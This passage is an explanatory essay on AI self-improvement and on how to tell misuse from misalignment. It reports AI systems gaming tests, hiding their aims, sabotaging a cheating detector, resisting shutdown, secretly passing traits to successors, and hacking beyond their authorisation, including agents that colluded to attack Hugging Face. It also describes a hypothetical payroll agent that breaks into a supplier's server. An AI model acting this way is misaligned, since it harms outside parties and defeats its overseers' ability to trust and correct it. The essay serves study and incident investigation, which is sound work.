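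In all these studies, researchers chose the bad examples, whereas a self-improving system learns bad behavior on its own. Shao and colleagues use this difference to distinguish their subject from emergent misalignment. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, from November 2025, comes closer to a real improvement loop. The researchers took a pretrained model, gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat makes the test program exit early with a signal that every test passed.

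The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it also became worse on tests of other bad behaviour that nobody had rewarded. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they had it work on the code of a safety research project, in 12% of cases it tried to weaken a tool for detecting cheating. Conventional safety training later made the model behave well in simple conversations, but not in some longer agentic tasks.

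Anthropic's most effective remedy was to state in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but the spread to other behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. As in the security class experiment, the same act did less damage when the model had permission for it.

The study does not show how often this happens in ordinary development, because the researchers supplied the documents about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it. *School of Reward Hacks*, a separate study from August 2025 by Mia Taylor, James Chua and colleagues, supports the general finding. They trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a text with keywords that a grader looks for. After this training, the model also expressed wishes to rule over people and tried to avoid being shut down.

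A self-improving agent can meet the conditions for this without anyone noticing. If some of the successful searches in the payroll agent's training records came from inflating the count, retraining teaches the model a kind of cheating that its operator has forbidden or never considered. The new version might then go beyond inflating counts and ignore the limits of its permission in general, which could lead to a break-in at the supplier.

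### Traits that pass to a successor

Removing every record of cheating before each round of training may not be enough to prevent this. *Subliminal Learning*, published in July 2025 by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, shows why. The researchers told a model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any reply that contained something other than numbers, and used the rest to train a second copy of the original model. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

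Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers made a teacher model misaligned by training it on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done. They then had it write numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to open questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

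The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model weights. When the researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, it did not acquire the preference. So the numbers do not contain a message about owls that any model could learn to decode.

A short calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and the student both start from weights θ, and a small change δ to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. For a given input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes. Training the student to reduce its squared error against the teacher's output moves its weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The dot product of this direction with δ is δᵀJᵀJδ, which is the squared length of Jδ and so cannot be negative. The student therefore moves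 towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs differ for many reasons besides δ and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, but only for a single small step of training, and real training takes many steps.

Self-improvement often meets the condition automatically. When an agent generates data and a training service retrains the same weights on it, the teacher and the student share a base model. They don't if a company trains each new model from scratch, although the old model's traits can still pass on through the explicit content of its data. The payroll company never trains from scratch. If its agent had picked up a disregard for other people's systems by round three, a careful reviewer could delete every record that mentioned an outside server, and the remaining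 records could still pass some of that disregard on to round four.

### How small chances add up

Any of these four mechanisms may be unlikely in a single round but likely over many. To illustrate, suppose each round has a 2% chance of introducing a harmful change that nobody notices. If the rounds are independent, the chance that 20 in a row go well is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one harmful change is about 33%. Over 50 rounds it is about 64%.

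Rounds of self-improvement are probably not independent, because each one builds on the last and, as Yang and colleagues point out, amplifies its results. A harmful change may therefore make the next one more likely, for example by weakening the checks that would have caught it. If the chance of a harmful change starts at 2% and grows by 0.2 percentage points each round, the chance of at least one over 20 rounds is about 55%. Experiments by Shao and colleagues suggest that the chance does vary over time. Safety declined gradually while a Qwen model trained itself for 200 steps. But an agent that learned through memory in a simulated customer-service job stayed stable until about round 60 and then collapsed, after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

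Dependence between rounds can also lower the total risk. Suppose half of all improvement loops have a sound evaluator and never admit a harmful change, while the other half have a poor one and admit a harmful change in 4% of rounds. The average is still 2% a round, but the chance that a randomly chosen loop admits at least one harmful change in 20 rounds is about 28%. The number of rounds then matters less than which kind of evaluator a company has, and a company that has run ten rounds without a harmful change has some reason to think it has the better kind.

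Selection also matters because a loop favors changes that score well. If the agent makes 20 proposals in one round, each has a 2% chance of gaming the score, and a proposal that games the score always wins, the same formula gives a 33% chance of adopting a harmful change in that round. So the number of versions a loop tries can matter as much as the number it adopts. The cheating version of the Darwin Gödel Machine was only two changes away from the original program, which shows how quickly selection can work. A loop may also undo harm if a later version happens to drop a bad change or a reviewer restores an older version.

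### Would a capable system avoid improving itself?

All four mechanisms assume that the AI improves itself. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a capable AI would have good reason not to. He was responding to a standard argument about AI risk that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more ability, so an AI that could improve itself would keep doing so until nobody could control it.

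Salib argues that an AI has the same three reasons to fear building a more capable successor that people have to fear building a more capable AI. Great ability is compatible with any goal, almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and protect itself, and nobody knows how to make a powerful system share a chosen goal. He uses "fear" as a metaphor, to mean that a system planning well in pursuit of a goal would act as if it feared a successor with a different one.

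Salib argues that an AI could not simply copy its goal into a successor, because a trained system does not necessarily pursue the objective its trainers wrote down. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game where the keys it needed were scarce. When they moved it to a game with plenty of keys, it collected them all before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value the keys themselves. Salib imagines a paperclip-making AI that has similarly learned to value bending metal. If it trains a successor on the original paperclip objective, the successor may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. To the first system, the successor would then be a rival with the wrong goal. The first system cannot copy its real goal across either, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that nobody can interpret.

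Salib argues that whether a system would hold back depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, to recognise the risk in doing so, and to align a successor. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument and GPT-4 could already explain it. Improving an AI takes the same understanding plus advanced research skill, and nobody has yet solved alignment. He therefore thinks the most likely result is a system that understands the danger before it can improve itself safely, and so waits. Salib predicted that progress would pause at roughly human-level ability, "at least if the AIs have their way", which would give people time to solve alignment first. He adds that a few such systems might coordinate on a pause more easily than rival companies can, for example by showing one another their code.

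One reply is that some improvements seem to carry little risk for the system that makes them, such as faster hardware, better tools or temporary copies of itself that it deletes after each task. Salib addresses two of these, arguing that a copy whose goal refers to itself would become a competitor and that a large gain in speed might change a system's priorities. His answer is weaker for small improvements, which a system could test on an isolated copy and reverse if they went badly. A long series of small improvements might still add up to a large change.

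A system might also accept the risk because the alternative is worse. If its developer plans to replace it next month, a successor that shares most of its goals may serve those goals better than a replacement that shares none. A system that learned to align its successors would align them to its own goals. Salib accepts this and hopes only that people would solve the alignment problem first.

The assumption that causes the most trouble is that self-improvement requires a system to understand itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed no view about its own future to improve, because a fixed search process prompted it to propose changes and kept the versions that worked. Salib excludes such cases from his argument because he does not count tools that people use to improve AI as self-improving, though he calls them "a serious danger". His definition is fair for the classic scenario he was answering,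 but it leaves out most of the self-improvement happening now. Models that can recite the argument for caution work on their own successors every day because their developers tell them to, and nothing in the published figures from Anthropic or OpenAI suggests the pause that Salib expected. His prediction concerned systems with stable goals of their own and the ability to resist, so it may not have been tested yet.

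If Salib is right, a system is unlikely to start improving itself against everyone's wishes, and harmful self-improvement is more likely to happen at someone's direction. That direction alone would not make the harm misuse. The head of security directed the payroll agent's improvement, but each of the four mechanisms could have caused the break-in without her intending it. Salib's argument also points to a different alignment failure, in which systems that feared more capable models might secretly corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their code to prevent anyone from building them. An agent with that fear, told to make itself better at finding flaws, might secretly sabotage the work.

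## Tests for telling misuse from misalignment

The payroll company's break-in could have come from a thieving manager, a planted document or a badly chosen score, and the damage to the supplier could look the same in every case. Researchers have proposed several tests for telling misuse from misalignment, based on who had bad intentions, what the system was trying to do, who gained from the outcome, or what would have prevented it. These tests sometimes give different results on the same facts.

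### Whose intent was bad

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) gives Google DeepMind's definitions, which depend on which actor, if any, has bad intent. Misuse occurs when a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Use includes modifying and deploying the system as well as instructing it, so the definition also covers a criminal who retrains a downloaded model. Misalignment occurs when the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The paper also defines two other categories: mistakes, where the system does not know that it will cause harm, and structural risks, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

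Under this test, the break-in in the payroll case is misuse if the head of security deliberately used the agent to get the supplier's files, since the AI developer presumably does not want its model to steal. If nobody at the company wanted the break-in, the label depends on whether the agent acted knowingly.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a very broad sense. In their fuller definition, a system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, which means it must be present in the system or in the process that trained it. The system does not have to be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. Suppose a system tells a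 joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral. The harm depends on a fact that nobody gave the system, so the joke is a mistake.

Under this definition, a system can act knowingly without having anything like a plan to do wrong. A loan-scoring program that marks down applicants from a minority group does so knowingly if some part of the program responds to their group. A system that sincerely believes a harmful action is good also acts knowingly if training taught it that belief. Shah and colleagues imagine a stock-trading system whose training rewards profit and penalises insider trading only when it is caught. That training may select for a system that sincerely believes its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraud.

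The same could happen to the payroll agent. Suppose version six attacks the supplier's server because it believes the payroll company owns it. If the belief came from an out-of-date list of servers, the reason lies outside the system and the break-in is a mistake. But the improvement loop may have favoured versions that were quick to assume ownership, because they searched more machines and reported more flaws. In that case, the scoring caused the belief, and the break-in is an alignment failure under the fuller definition. Asking the agent what it believed would not distinguish the two cases, because it would give the same answer in both.

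If harm is measured against the developer's intent, harm that the developer itself intends, for example by building a model to rob its customers, counts as neither misuse nor misalignment. The definitions also assume that it is clear who the developer is. After six rounds it is less clear, because the AI company trained the original weights but the payroll company chose the score and paid for the retraining. The fuller definition refers to the system's designers, and the payroll company is now partly a designer. If the agent ignores an order from the head of security to leave the billing system alone over a weekend, it goes against her wishes, but the AI company may have no view on the matter.

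The two definitions can also apply to a single act. If the head of security has an agent steal for her, and the agent knows its developer forbids theft, she is misusing the agent and it is knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights. They grouped the risks by the kind of defence each needs, because stopping a hostile user takes different measures from stopping a hostile system. They did not design the areas to identify the single cause of an incident.

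Their approach covers only part of self-directed improvement. They expect AI systems to speed up AI research by doing the kind of work human researchers do, and their approach covers a misaligned system that sabotages this work. But they do not expect systems to edit their own weights in the foreseeable future, and leave that risk to later research. They also set aside goal drift, a change in a system's goals as it reasons and learns during use, because they judged in 2025 that models were still too weak at learning in this way. The payroll case falls somewhere in between, since the agent learns from its own notes and a training service changes the weights using records the agent collected. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, an agent's notes nearly halved its refusals of requests for malicious code, which suggests that behaviour can drift without a powerful ability to learn.

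Not every official scheme separates misalignment from mistakes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary reliability problems. An agent that games its score and an agent that misreads a list of servers could therefore get the same label, although they need different repairs. Shah and colleagues classify loss of control by its cause. They call it misuse if someone deliberately sets a system loose, misalignment if a system escapes control against everyone's wishes, and a structural risk if people gradually hand over control.

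### What the system was trying to do

Under an older test, a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what its operator wants, whether the operator's purpose is good or bad. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined intent alignment as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". His stereotypical bad case is an AI that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

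This test sorts the simple versions of the payroll case well. If the head of security wanted the supplier's files and the agent fetched them, the agent was intent-aligned and the harm is misuse. If she wanted flaws in the company's own software and the agent attacked the wrong server while looking for them, the agent was still intent-aligned but made a mistake. If the agent was trying to raise its count regardless of what she wanted, it was misaligned.

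Christiano defines alignment by a system's motives, not by its knowledge or ability. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned, because it was trying to do what the employer wanted. Better information would make it more useful without making it more aligned.

For the same reason, a faithful system can build an unfaithful successor, and Christiano includes this among the errors that an aligned AI might make. Aligning a successor is a hard technical problem, and a system that wants to solve it may lack the skill. Shah and colleagues hope that safety research can keep pace with AI progress through "bootstrapping", in which each aligned model does its best to align the next, but its best may not be good enough. Version three of the payroll agent might honestly choose the records that it thinks will make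 the next version most useful, and produce a version four that pursues only the count. Version four would then be misaligned because version three, though aligned, made a mistake.

Someone also has to decide who "you" refers to. If the head of security orders a theft and the agent refuses, it is not trying to do what she wants, so it is misaligned with her, although her employer and the AI developer would both approve. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, avoid this confusion by naming an "alignment target", the group whose goals the system should share, which might be the designers, the users or all of humanity. They also argue that alignment can make misuse easier, which fits the case of an agent that steals the files as ordered.

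Establishing what a system is "trying" to do is harder. Christiano, like Salib, warns against assuming that a system's goal is whatever its training optimised for. The payroll loop selected for a high count, but version six may have learned to probe every server it can reach without having the count as a goal at all. Probing happened to raise the count in earlier rounds.

Critics of the definition ask how to distinguish an agent that is wrong about a person's wishes from one that is pursuing something else. Suppose the payroll agent studies the changes that staff have approved, notices that they always approve a higher count, and concludes that the head of security wants as many flaws as possible from any source. It could describe its break-in as an attempt to please her. One clue is how the agent handles doubt. Christiano expects an aligned system to clarify its operator's wishes in the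 way it thinks she would want, weighing the importance of a decision and its own confidence against the annoyance of asking. If the agent had good reason to wonder whose server it was attacking and could have asked in one line, but did not, it does not seem to have been trying very hard to do what she wanted.

Another objection is that the definition classifies some serious problems as failures of competence rather than alignment. An AI may be trying to help even as it badly misjudges what people value or leaves them open to manipulation by other AIs. Classifying the result as a mistake does not indicate how much damage it did.

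### Whose values the outcome served

*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020), an essay published by the research group AI Impacts, classifies disasters by whose values the outcome reflects. A disaster is misuse if the people involved wanted the bad outcome, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators did not, and an accident if the people in power did not want it but an error brought it about.

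Grace introduces these definitions to show where they break down. A man called Bob is deciding whether to use an AI system that devises business strategy. His business will thrive if he uses it and struggle if he doesn't. These systems slowly gather resources and influence, and their real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that if this continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as company owners who believe climate change will be catastrophic keep running petrol vehicles. Eventually the systems spend all the resources in the universe on keeping many twenty-first-century businesses thriving, which leaves the future worthless.

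All three labels seem to fit. The outcome satisfies the AI systems' strange values, which suggests misalignment. But it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, preferring a good business now to a long and glorious human future, which suggests misuse. The technology's makers and the legislators who left the decision to Bob may have made an error, which suggests an accident. Grace concludes that Bob and the AI chose the outcome together, and that it required both his misuse and the AI's misalignment. She thinks this is a natural way for the future to be destroyed, rather than a rare exception, in an economy where AI offers people something they want at the expense of distant others.

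Her question still works when only one party gains. If the head of security passes the supplier's files to a friend who trades in stolen data, the outcome serves her purposes. If the files sit unread on the payroll company's disk and only the count improved, the outcome serves no person's purposes, and the score is the likely cause.

But someone can gain from an outcome without causing it. A competitor might win customers because of the break-in without having known about it. The head of security might receive a bonus for the high count and be horrified to learn how the agent achieved it. A mistake may benefit nobody. The answer can also depend on when someone applies the test. Bob's system serves Bob in its first year, and the outcome clearly reflects the system's goals only centuries later. The payroll agent's early versions found real flaws and made the company safer, so someone who applied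 the test after round three would have found nothing wrong.

### What would have prevented the harm

In the online discussion of Grace's essay, one reader argued that Bob's story is less of a problem for the labels than it seems, because the story would turn out well if people solved either what they normally call misalignment or what they normally call misuse. The labels can therefore still help people find remedies even when both apply.

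One possible test consists of two questions. Would the harm have occurred if the operator had meant well and everything else had stayed the same? Would it have occurred if the system had been trying to do what its operator wanted and everything else had stayed the same?

| Harm with a well-meaning operator? | Harm with a faithful system? | Classification | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Misuse | The head of security asks for the supplier's files and the agent fetches them |
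| Yes | No | Alignment failure | She wants the company's own flaws found, but the agent attacks anything that raises its count |
| No | No | Misuse and misalignment were both necessary | She knows that the agent strays onto other firms' servers and keeps it running for her bonus |
| Yes | Yes | A mistake, a structural cause, or two causes that were each sufficient | An out-of-date list names the supplier's server as the company's own |

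Bob's case belongs in the third row, because a Bob who cared about the distant future would not have bought the system, and a faithful system would not have taken over. The fourth row needs another question because it combines different situations. If the head of security ordered the theft, but the agent would have broken in anyway to raise its count, replacing either one would leave the other to cause the harm. Investigators should therefore also ask whether the harm would have occurred with both a well-meaning operator and a faithful system. If it would not have, misuse and misalignment were each sufficient to cause it. If it would have, the cause was a mistake or something structural. Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk helps to separate mistakes from structural harms, since a better safety control on one system can prevent only the former.

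The table counts an agent as faithful if it does what its operator wants. If faithfulness meant following the developer's wishes instead, a faithful agent would have refused to steal, and the theft in the first row would move to the third. That version of the test is useful for judging whether the developer's safety training worked. It is less useful for distinguishing misuse from misalignment, because it classifies every case where a model obeys a criminal against its developer's wishes as involving misalignment.

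Another reader of Grace's essay raised a harder objection. Bob could still use a perfectly faithful AI, and he would probably be more willing to, because it really would try to help his business succeed. Replacing the system therefore also changes what the operator does. A further reply was that a faithful AI would eventually hand control of its resources to Bob, which would not make the future worthless even if everybody had such an AI. That may be too optimistic about what millions of competing operators like Bob would do with their resources, but it does answer Grace's example, where the future is worthless because the machines' values prevail.

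The same effect could occur at the payroll company. If everybody trusted the agent completely, the company might drop its remaining checks and give the agent access to more of its network. An honest mistake could then do more damage than the misaligned agent did under supervision. For this reason, the two questions are asked with everything else held fixed. They are suited to explaining past harm, but anyone predicting the effect of a better system must also account for changes in people's behaviour.

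Competition also makes the operator question ambiguous. One reader pointed out that Bob cannot really choose between a thriving business and a good future, because if he refuses the system, other people will use it and AI will take over anyway. He might gladly sign a contract banning such systems if everyone else signed too. Replacing only Bob with a better person would not prevent the harm, but replacing every operator with a better one would. Investigators therefore have to say how many operators the test replaces. If the harm is prevented only when all of them are replaced, the cause is at least partly structural.

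Well-meaning people can also be careless. The staff who approved four rounds of changes based only on the score wanted no harm, so replacing them with other well-meaning people changes nothing. Under the test, the result would count as an alignment failure or a mistake, although a more careful group might have prevented it. A company that wants to learn from the incident could separately ask whether a careful operator would have prevented it.

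Finally, a self-improvement loop involves chance, so the answers may be matters of degree. Suppose the payroll loop runs 100 times with the original people and model, and 30 of the runs end in a break-in. With a well-meaning head of security, there are 27 break-ins, and with a faithful system there are two. Her intentions then account for three of the 30 break-ins, and the system's lack of faithfulness accounts for 28. These numbers can add up to more than 30 because some break-ins may require both causes. A yes-or-no answer would hide how much more one cause matters than the other.

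### Coding by actor, intent and timing

A more mechanical method is to answer a fixed set of questions and leave the label until later. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, do this for 1,725 risks that they extracted from 74 documents. Their project, run from MIT, began because researchers used the same word for different risks and different words for the same risk. One part of it classifies each risk by its causes, using three codes:

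- **Entity** records whether a human or an AI system made the decision or took the action that causes the risk.
- **Intent** records whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing** records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, when the model goes into use.

Each code also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The documents contained enough information to code 1,480 of the risks.

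If the head of security planned the theft, the codes are human, intentional and after deployment. If the agent attacked the wrong server because of a bad list, the codes are AI, unintentional and after deployment. The alignment failure is harder to code because the break-in was an expected outcome of the agent's pursuit of a high count but an unexpected outcome of the company's pursuit of safer software. Slattery and colleagues do not specify whose goal counts. The most natural reading is that the goal of whichever entity caused the risk counts, which would make this case AI and intentional.

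Separate codes help two investigators who disagree find out where. They may both think that the agent caused the break-in and differ only over intent. If they argued only about whether to call the case "misuse", they might not notice that they agree on the cause.

But the codes work less well when causes combine. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from interactions between human decisions and AI behaviour, and that their scheme simplifies this. They coded 21% of the risks as "other" because the source described such an interaction or left the cause ambiguous. Bob's case would go in this category, along with risks whose causes were described vaguely. The scheme was also designed to compare how documents describe risks in general, so classifying a single incident goes beyond its purpose.

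Timing is especially hard to classify in self-improvement because the system is deployed repeatedly. While version five is in use, the training service is preparing version six. A fault introduced at this stage enters version six before that version is deployed, but long after the original model was deployed. An investigator would probably have to choose "other", which also covers risks with no stated time. The loop may have an exact record of every round, but that detail would be lost in the classification.

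### Putting a date on every answer

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A system is statically aligned with a group if its goals agree with the group's goals now, even if they later diverge. It is dynamically aligned if the agreement lasts indefinitely even when the group's goals change, perhaps because its underlying goal is to do whatever the group wants at the time. They warn that static alignment may quickly turn into misalignment.

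Their distinction concerns changes in what people want. For example, the payroll company might tell its agent to attack the payments module and then sell that module to another firm. A statically aligned agent would keep attacking the module after the sale. Self-improvement can also cause misalignment, because the system can change while the company's goals stay the same. Extending the idea to this case seems reasonable, since alignment in both cases depends on a match between what people want and what the system does, and either can change. An answer to "is it aligned?" should therefore specify a time and, for a self-improving system, a version.

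One possible history of the payroll agent shows why:

| Version | What changed | Head of security | What this version does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New instructions | Wants the company's own flaws found | Searches the company's software faithfully |
| 2 | A scanning tool that follows network links | No change | Scans the supplier's server by mistake |
| 3 | A note that records the scan as a success | No change | Repeats the mistake |
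| 4 | Weights retrained on the records | No change | Learns the true owner and keeps scanning to raise its count |
| 5 | Further retraining | Discovers the outside scans and keeps the agent because the count is good | Scans more outside servers |
| 6 | Further retraining | No change since version 5 | Breaks in and copies files |

The agent was faithful for three versions, although it was already making a mistake, and became misaligned at version four, two rounds before the break-in. The head of security meant well until version five. Judging version six alone would miss most of this history. At version five, a well-meaning manager would have stopped the agent, and a faithful agent would not have been scanning other firms' servers, so by the two-question test both failures were necessary for the break-in. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, version six is misaligned, but the head of security's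 conduct is misuse only if she used the agent intending to cause harm, and she may only have hoped that nothing would happen.

The two-question test must specify when the imagined replacement takes place. Suppose investigators ask whether a faithful system would have prevented the break-in. The answer is yes if they imagine replacing version six with a faithful one. It is probably no if they imagine starting with a faithful system in round one, because version one was already faithful and the loop still produced version four. The answer to the question about the operator also depends on timing. Replacing the head of security in round one with someone who means well would not help unless that person also acted differently in round five.

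Investigators should therefore classify each version as well as the final outcome, recording what the version was trying to do, what it got wrong and what the operator knew at the time. These classifications also affect how the operator repairs the system. If the payroll company looked only for the last faithful version, it would restore version three, which still has the scanning tool and the note listing the supplier's server as a success. Another round of retraining could then produce version four again.

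## Gathering the evidence to classify an incident

The payroll company knows that its agent broke into the supplier's server. To apply any of the tests for telling misuse from misalignment, it also has to find out what the head of security asked for, what each version of the agent was doing, and what would have happened if the request or the agent had been different. The order matters because a careless early step can destroy evidence that a later one needs. For instance, an investigator who begins by questioning the agent may cause it to write new notes over the memory she wanted to examine.

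### Preserving every version

The company should first stop the loop and copy everything it produced. For each version, it needs the weights, instructions, tools and notes, the records that the training service used, and the score. It should also keep the changes that the loop rejected and the code for the program that confirmed flaws, since the scores are hard to interpret without it. It should store the copies where the agent cannot change them. Logs from the supplier's equipment are especially valuable if the agent could not have altered them.

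Locking away the dangerous version protects outsiders just as well as deleting it, as long as somebody can still run it in isolation later. Even so, managers may want to delete it at once.

These copies show what changed in each round and which changes the scoring favoured. If the count jumped in the round when the agent began reporting flaws on outside servers, the score was rewarding trespass. The copies may also expose tampering, such as a batch of training records that no version of the agent generated. But untouched records do not prove that everyone meant well, because the head of security could have chosen a score that favoured break-ins and let the loop train the agent to commit them.

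### Recovering the instructions and permissions

Next, investigators collect every instruction that reached the agent, not only the head of security's sentence. The developer may have supplied standing instructions, staff may have added comments when they approved the first two rounds, and the agent may have read requests in documents or messages from other programs. Investigators also list the agent's accounts, passwords and network connections, and record who granted each one and when.

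Records of how and when the agent got its access help separate what the head of security asked for from what she made possible. Suppose the agent entered the supplier's server with a valid password. If the company's software had used that password for years to fetch updates, investigators would learn little about her from finding it there. But if she gave it to the agent the evening before round six, she would need to explain why.

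The manager's emails, and what she did with the supplier's files once she had them, are better evidence of her intent than the wording of her prompt. An honest manager would write "Make yourself better at finding flaws in our software", but so would a thief who expected colleagues to read it. The lack of any mention of other firms' servers also doesn't amount to permission to access them.

### Finding the first harmful version

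Investigators then run each preserved version in a sealed copy of the company's network, with a stand-in for the supplier's server, and look for the earliest one that breaks in. They can test every version if there are six, but if there are hundreds they might test the middle one, decide which half contains the change, and repeat. That shortcut works only if the behaviour persists once it appears, and a self-improvement loop can remove a behaviour and later reintroduce it.

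A version that breaks in only occasionally is easy to miss in testing. If it does so in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no break-in in 40 runs is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Forty clean runs therefore make a high break-in rate unlikely but do not rule out a low one.

The result shows when the change happened and which notes, tools or training records arrived with it, but it does not explain the behaviour. In the payroll agent's possible history described earlier, someone who looked only for the first outside scan would pick version two, which made a mistake, and might miss version four, which became misaligned.

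### Reading the recorded reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. Investigators can read it along with the agent's notes, messages and code comments. A June report by METR (2026) rates incidents on two scales that suit this step, one for how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and one for what it did to avoid detection or hide evidence.

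In the payroll case, investigators would look for any sign that version six had correctly identified the server's owner. If it wrote that the server belonged to the supplier and carried on, its actions would be hard to explain as an honest mistake. If it wrote that the server belonged to the payroll company, investigators should check what it had read by then. The mistake would be less excusable if the agent had opened a file naming the real owner an hour earlier than if it had only an out-of-date list.

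Recorded reasoning can show that certain considerations came up, but not that they determined the model's action, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that leaves out what drove its choice.

### Rerunning with one thing changed

The most informative step is to replay the last stage of the loop, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the investigators give version six the assignment it had when it broke in and run it 40 times in the sealed network. They then change only the instruction, adding that the agent must not touch any machine outside a named list. Finally, they restore the original instruction and replace version six with the model as it was before it first modified itself.

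| What the investigators run | Break-ins in 40 runs | Fall from the first row | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version six, original instruction | 12 (30%) | | |
| Version six, instruction with explicit limits | 10 (25%) | 5 points | −15 to 25 |
| Model before its first self-modification, original instruction | 2 (5%) | 25 points | 9 to 41 |

The interval shows how much chance alone could have moved the result. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, it extends 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] either side of the difference. For the instruction, the margin is about 20 points either way, so the comparison is inconclusive, and the data fit a large benefit from explicit limits, no benefit, or some harm. For the earlier self-modification, the margin is about 16 points either way, and the whole interval is above zero. The changes made during the six rounds therefore very probably raised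 the rate of break-ins, though the true effect could be anywhere from 9 to 41 points.

Narrowing the interval for the instruction to 5 points either way would take about 600 runs per condition. But more runs would not fix a weakness in the design. The investigators added the explicit limits only after six rounds of change under the old instruction. Limits in place from round one might have prevented the loop from producing version six. Testing that would mean running the whole loop many times from the start, which would take far more resources.

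The comparison between models has a different weakness, in that the original model may have broken in less often because it lacked the skill. Investigators can check by telling both models that they may enter the stand-in server and counting how many times each succeeds. If the original model gets in nearly every time once it has permission, a lack of skill does not explain the difference.

### Why a cause is not yet an intention

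Even if skill is ruled out as the explanation, the 25 points measure the effect of the changes, not what anyone intended by them. The numbers would look the same if an insider had committed misuse by slipping examples of break-ins into the training records, or if, without any misuse, version six had learned to raise its count regardless of who owned the machine or had inherited a false note about the owner.

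More reruns can help distinguish between some of these explanations. Investigators could delete the note about the server, or place a notice on the stand-in machine naming its real owner. If version six still breaks in on about 30% of runs, it was probably not mistaken about ownership. Investigators could also tell the agent that flaws on outside machines no longer count. If the break-ins then stop, the agent was probably trying to raise the count. If an agent switches methods whenever investigators block one and still reaches the same result, that is stronger evidence of a goal than any single run.

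Reruns provide even less evidence about the head of security. Even if they show that her wording had little effect, she might have known what the loop was turning into and kept the innocent sentence for that reason. A large effect wouldn't establish misuse either, because she may have left out limits through carelessness. Investigators can't rerun her decisions, so the case for misuse has to rest on what she knew, wrote and did.

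### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened while companies were evaluating how well their models could hack, and did not involve self-improvement. But investigators had to infer what the AI agents were trying to do from the same kinds of evidence as in a self-improvement case, and someone had to classify each incident.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They compromised parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week later.

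The first accounts of the models' motives did not suggest malice. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. OpenAI had said the models acted without malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Two longer reports followed on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents with their unedited reasoning. OpenAI's report is based on a wider range of evidence, including evidence from the training of the models involved.

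Nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack. METR found that each agent had been instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents often recorded that what they were doing was unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, but such objections rarely stopped any of the agents. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. The finding about awareness comes from samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, so it cannot show what proportion of the 700 agents knew they were out of bounds.

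This evidence changes the July picture. The agents may not have wanted to damage Hugging Face, but many of them apparently acted knowingly against their developer's intent, which is enough for misalignment. OpenAI also calls the behaviour misaligned, so the two investigations do not conflict on the label.

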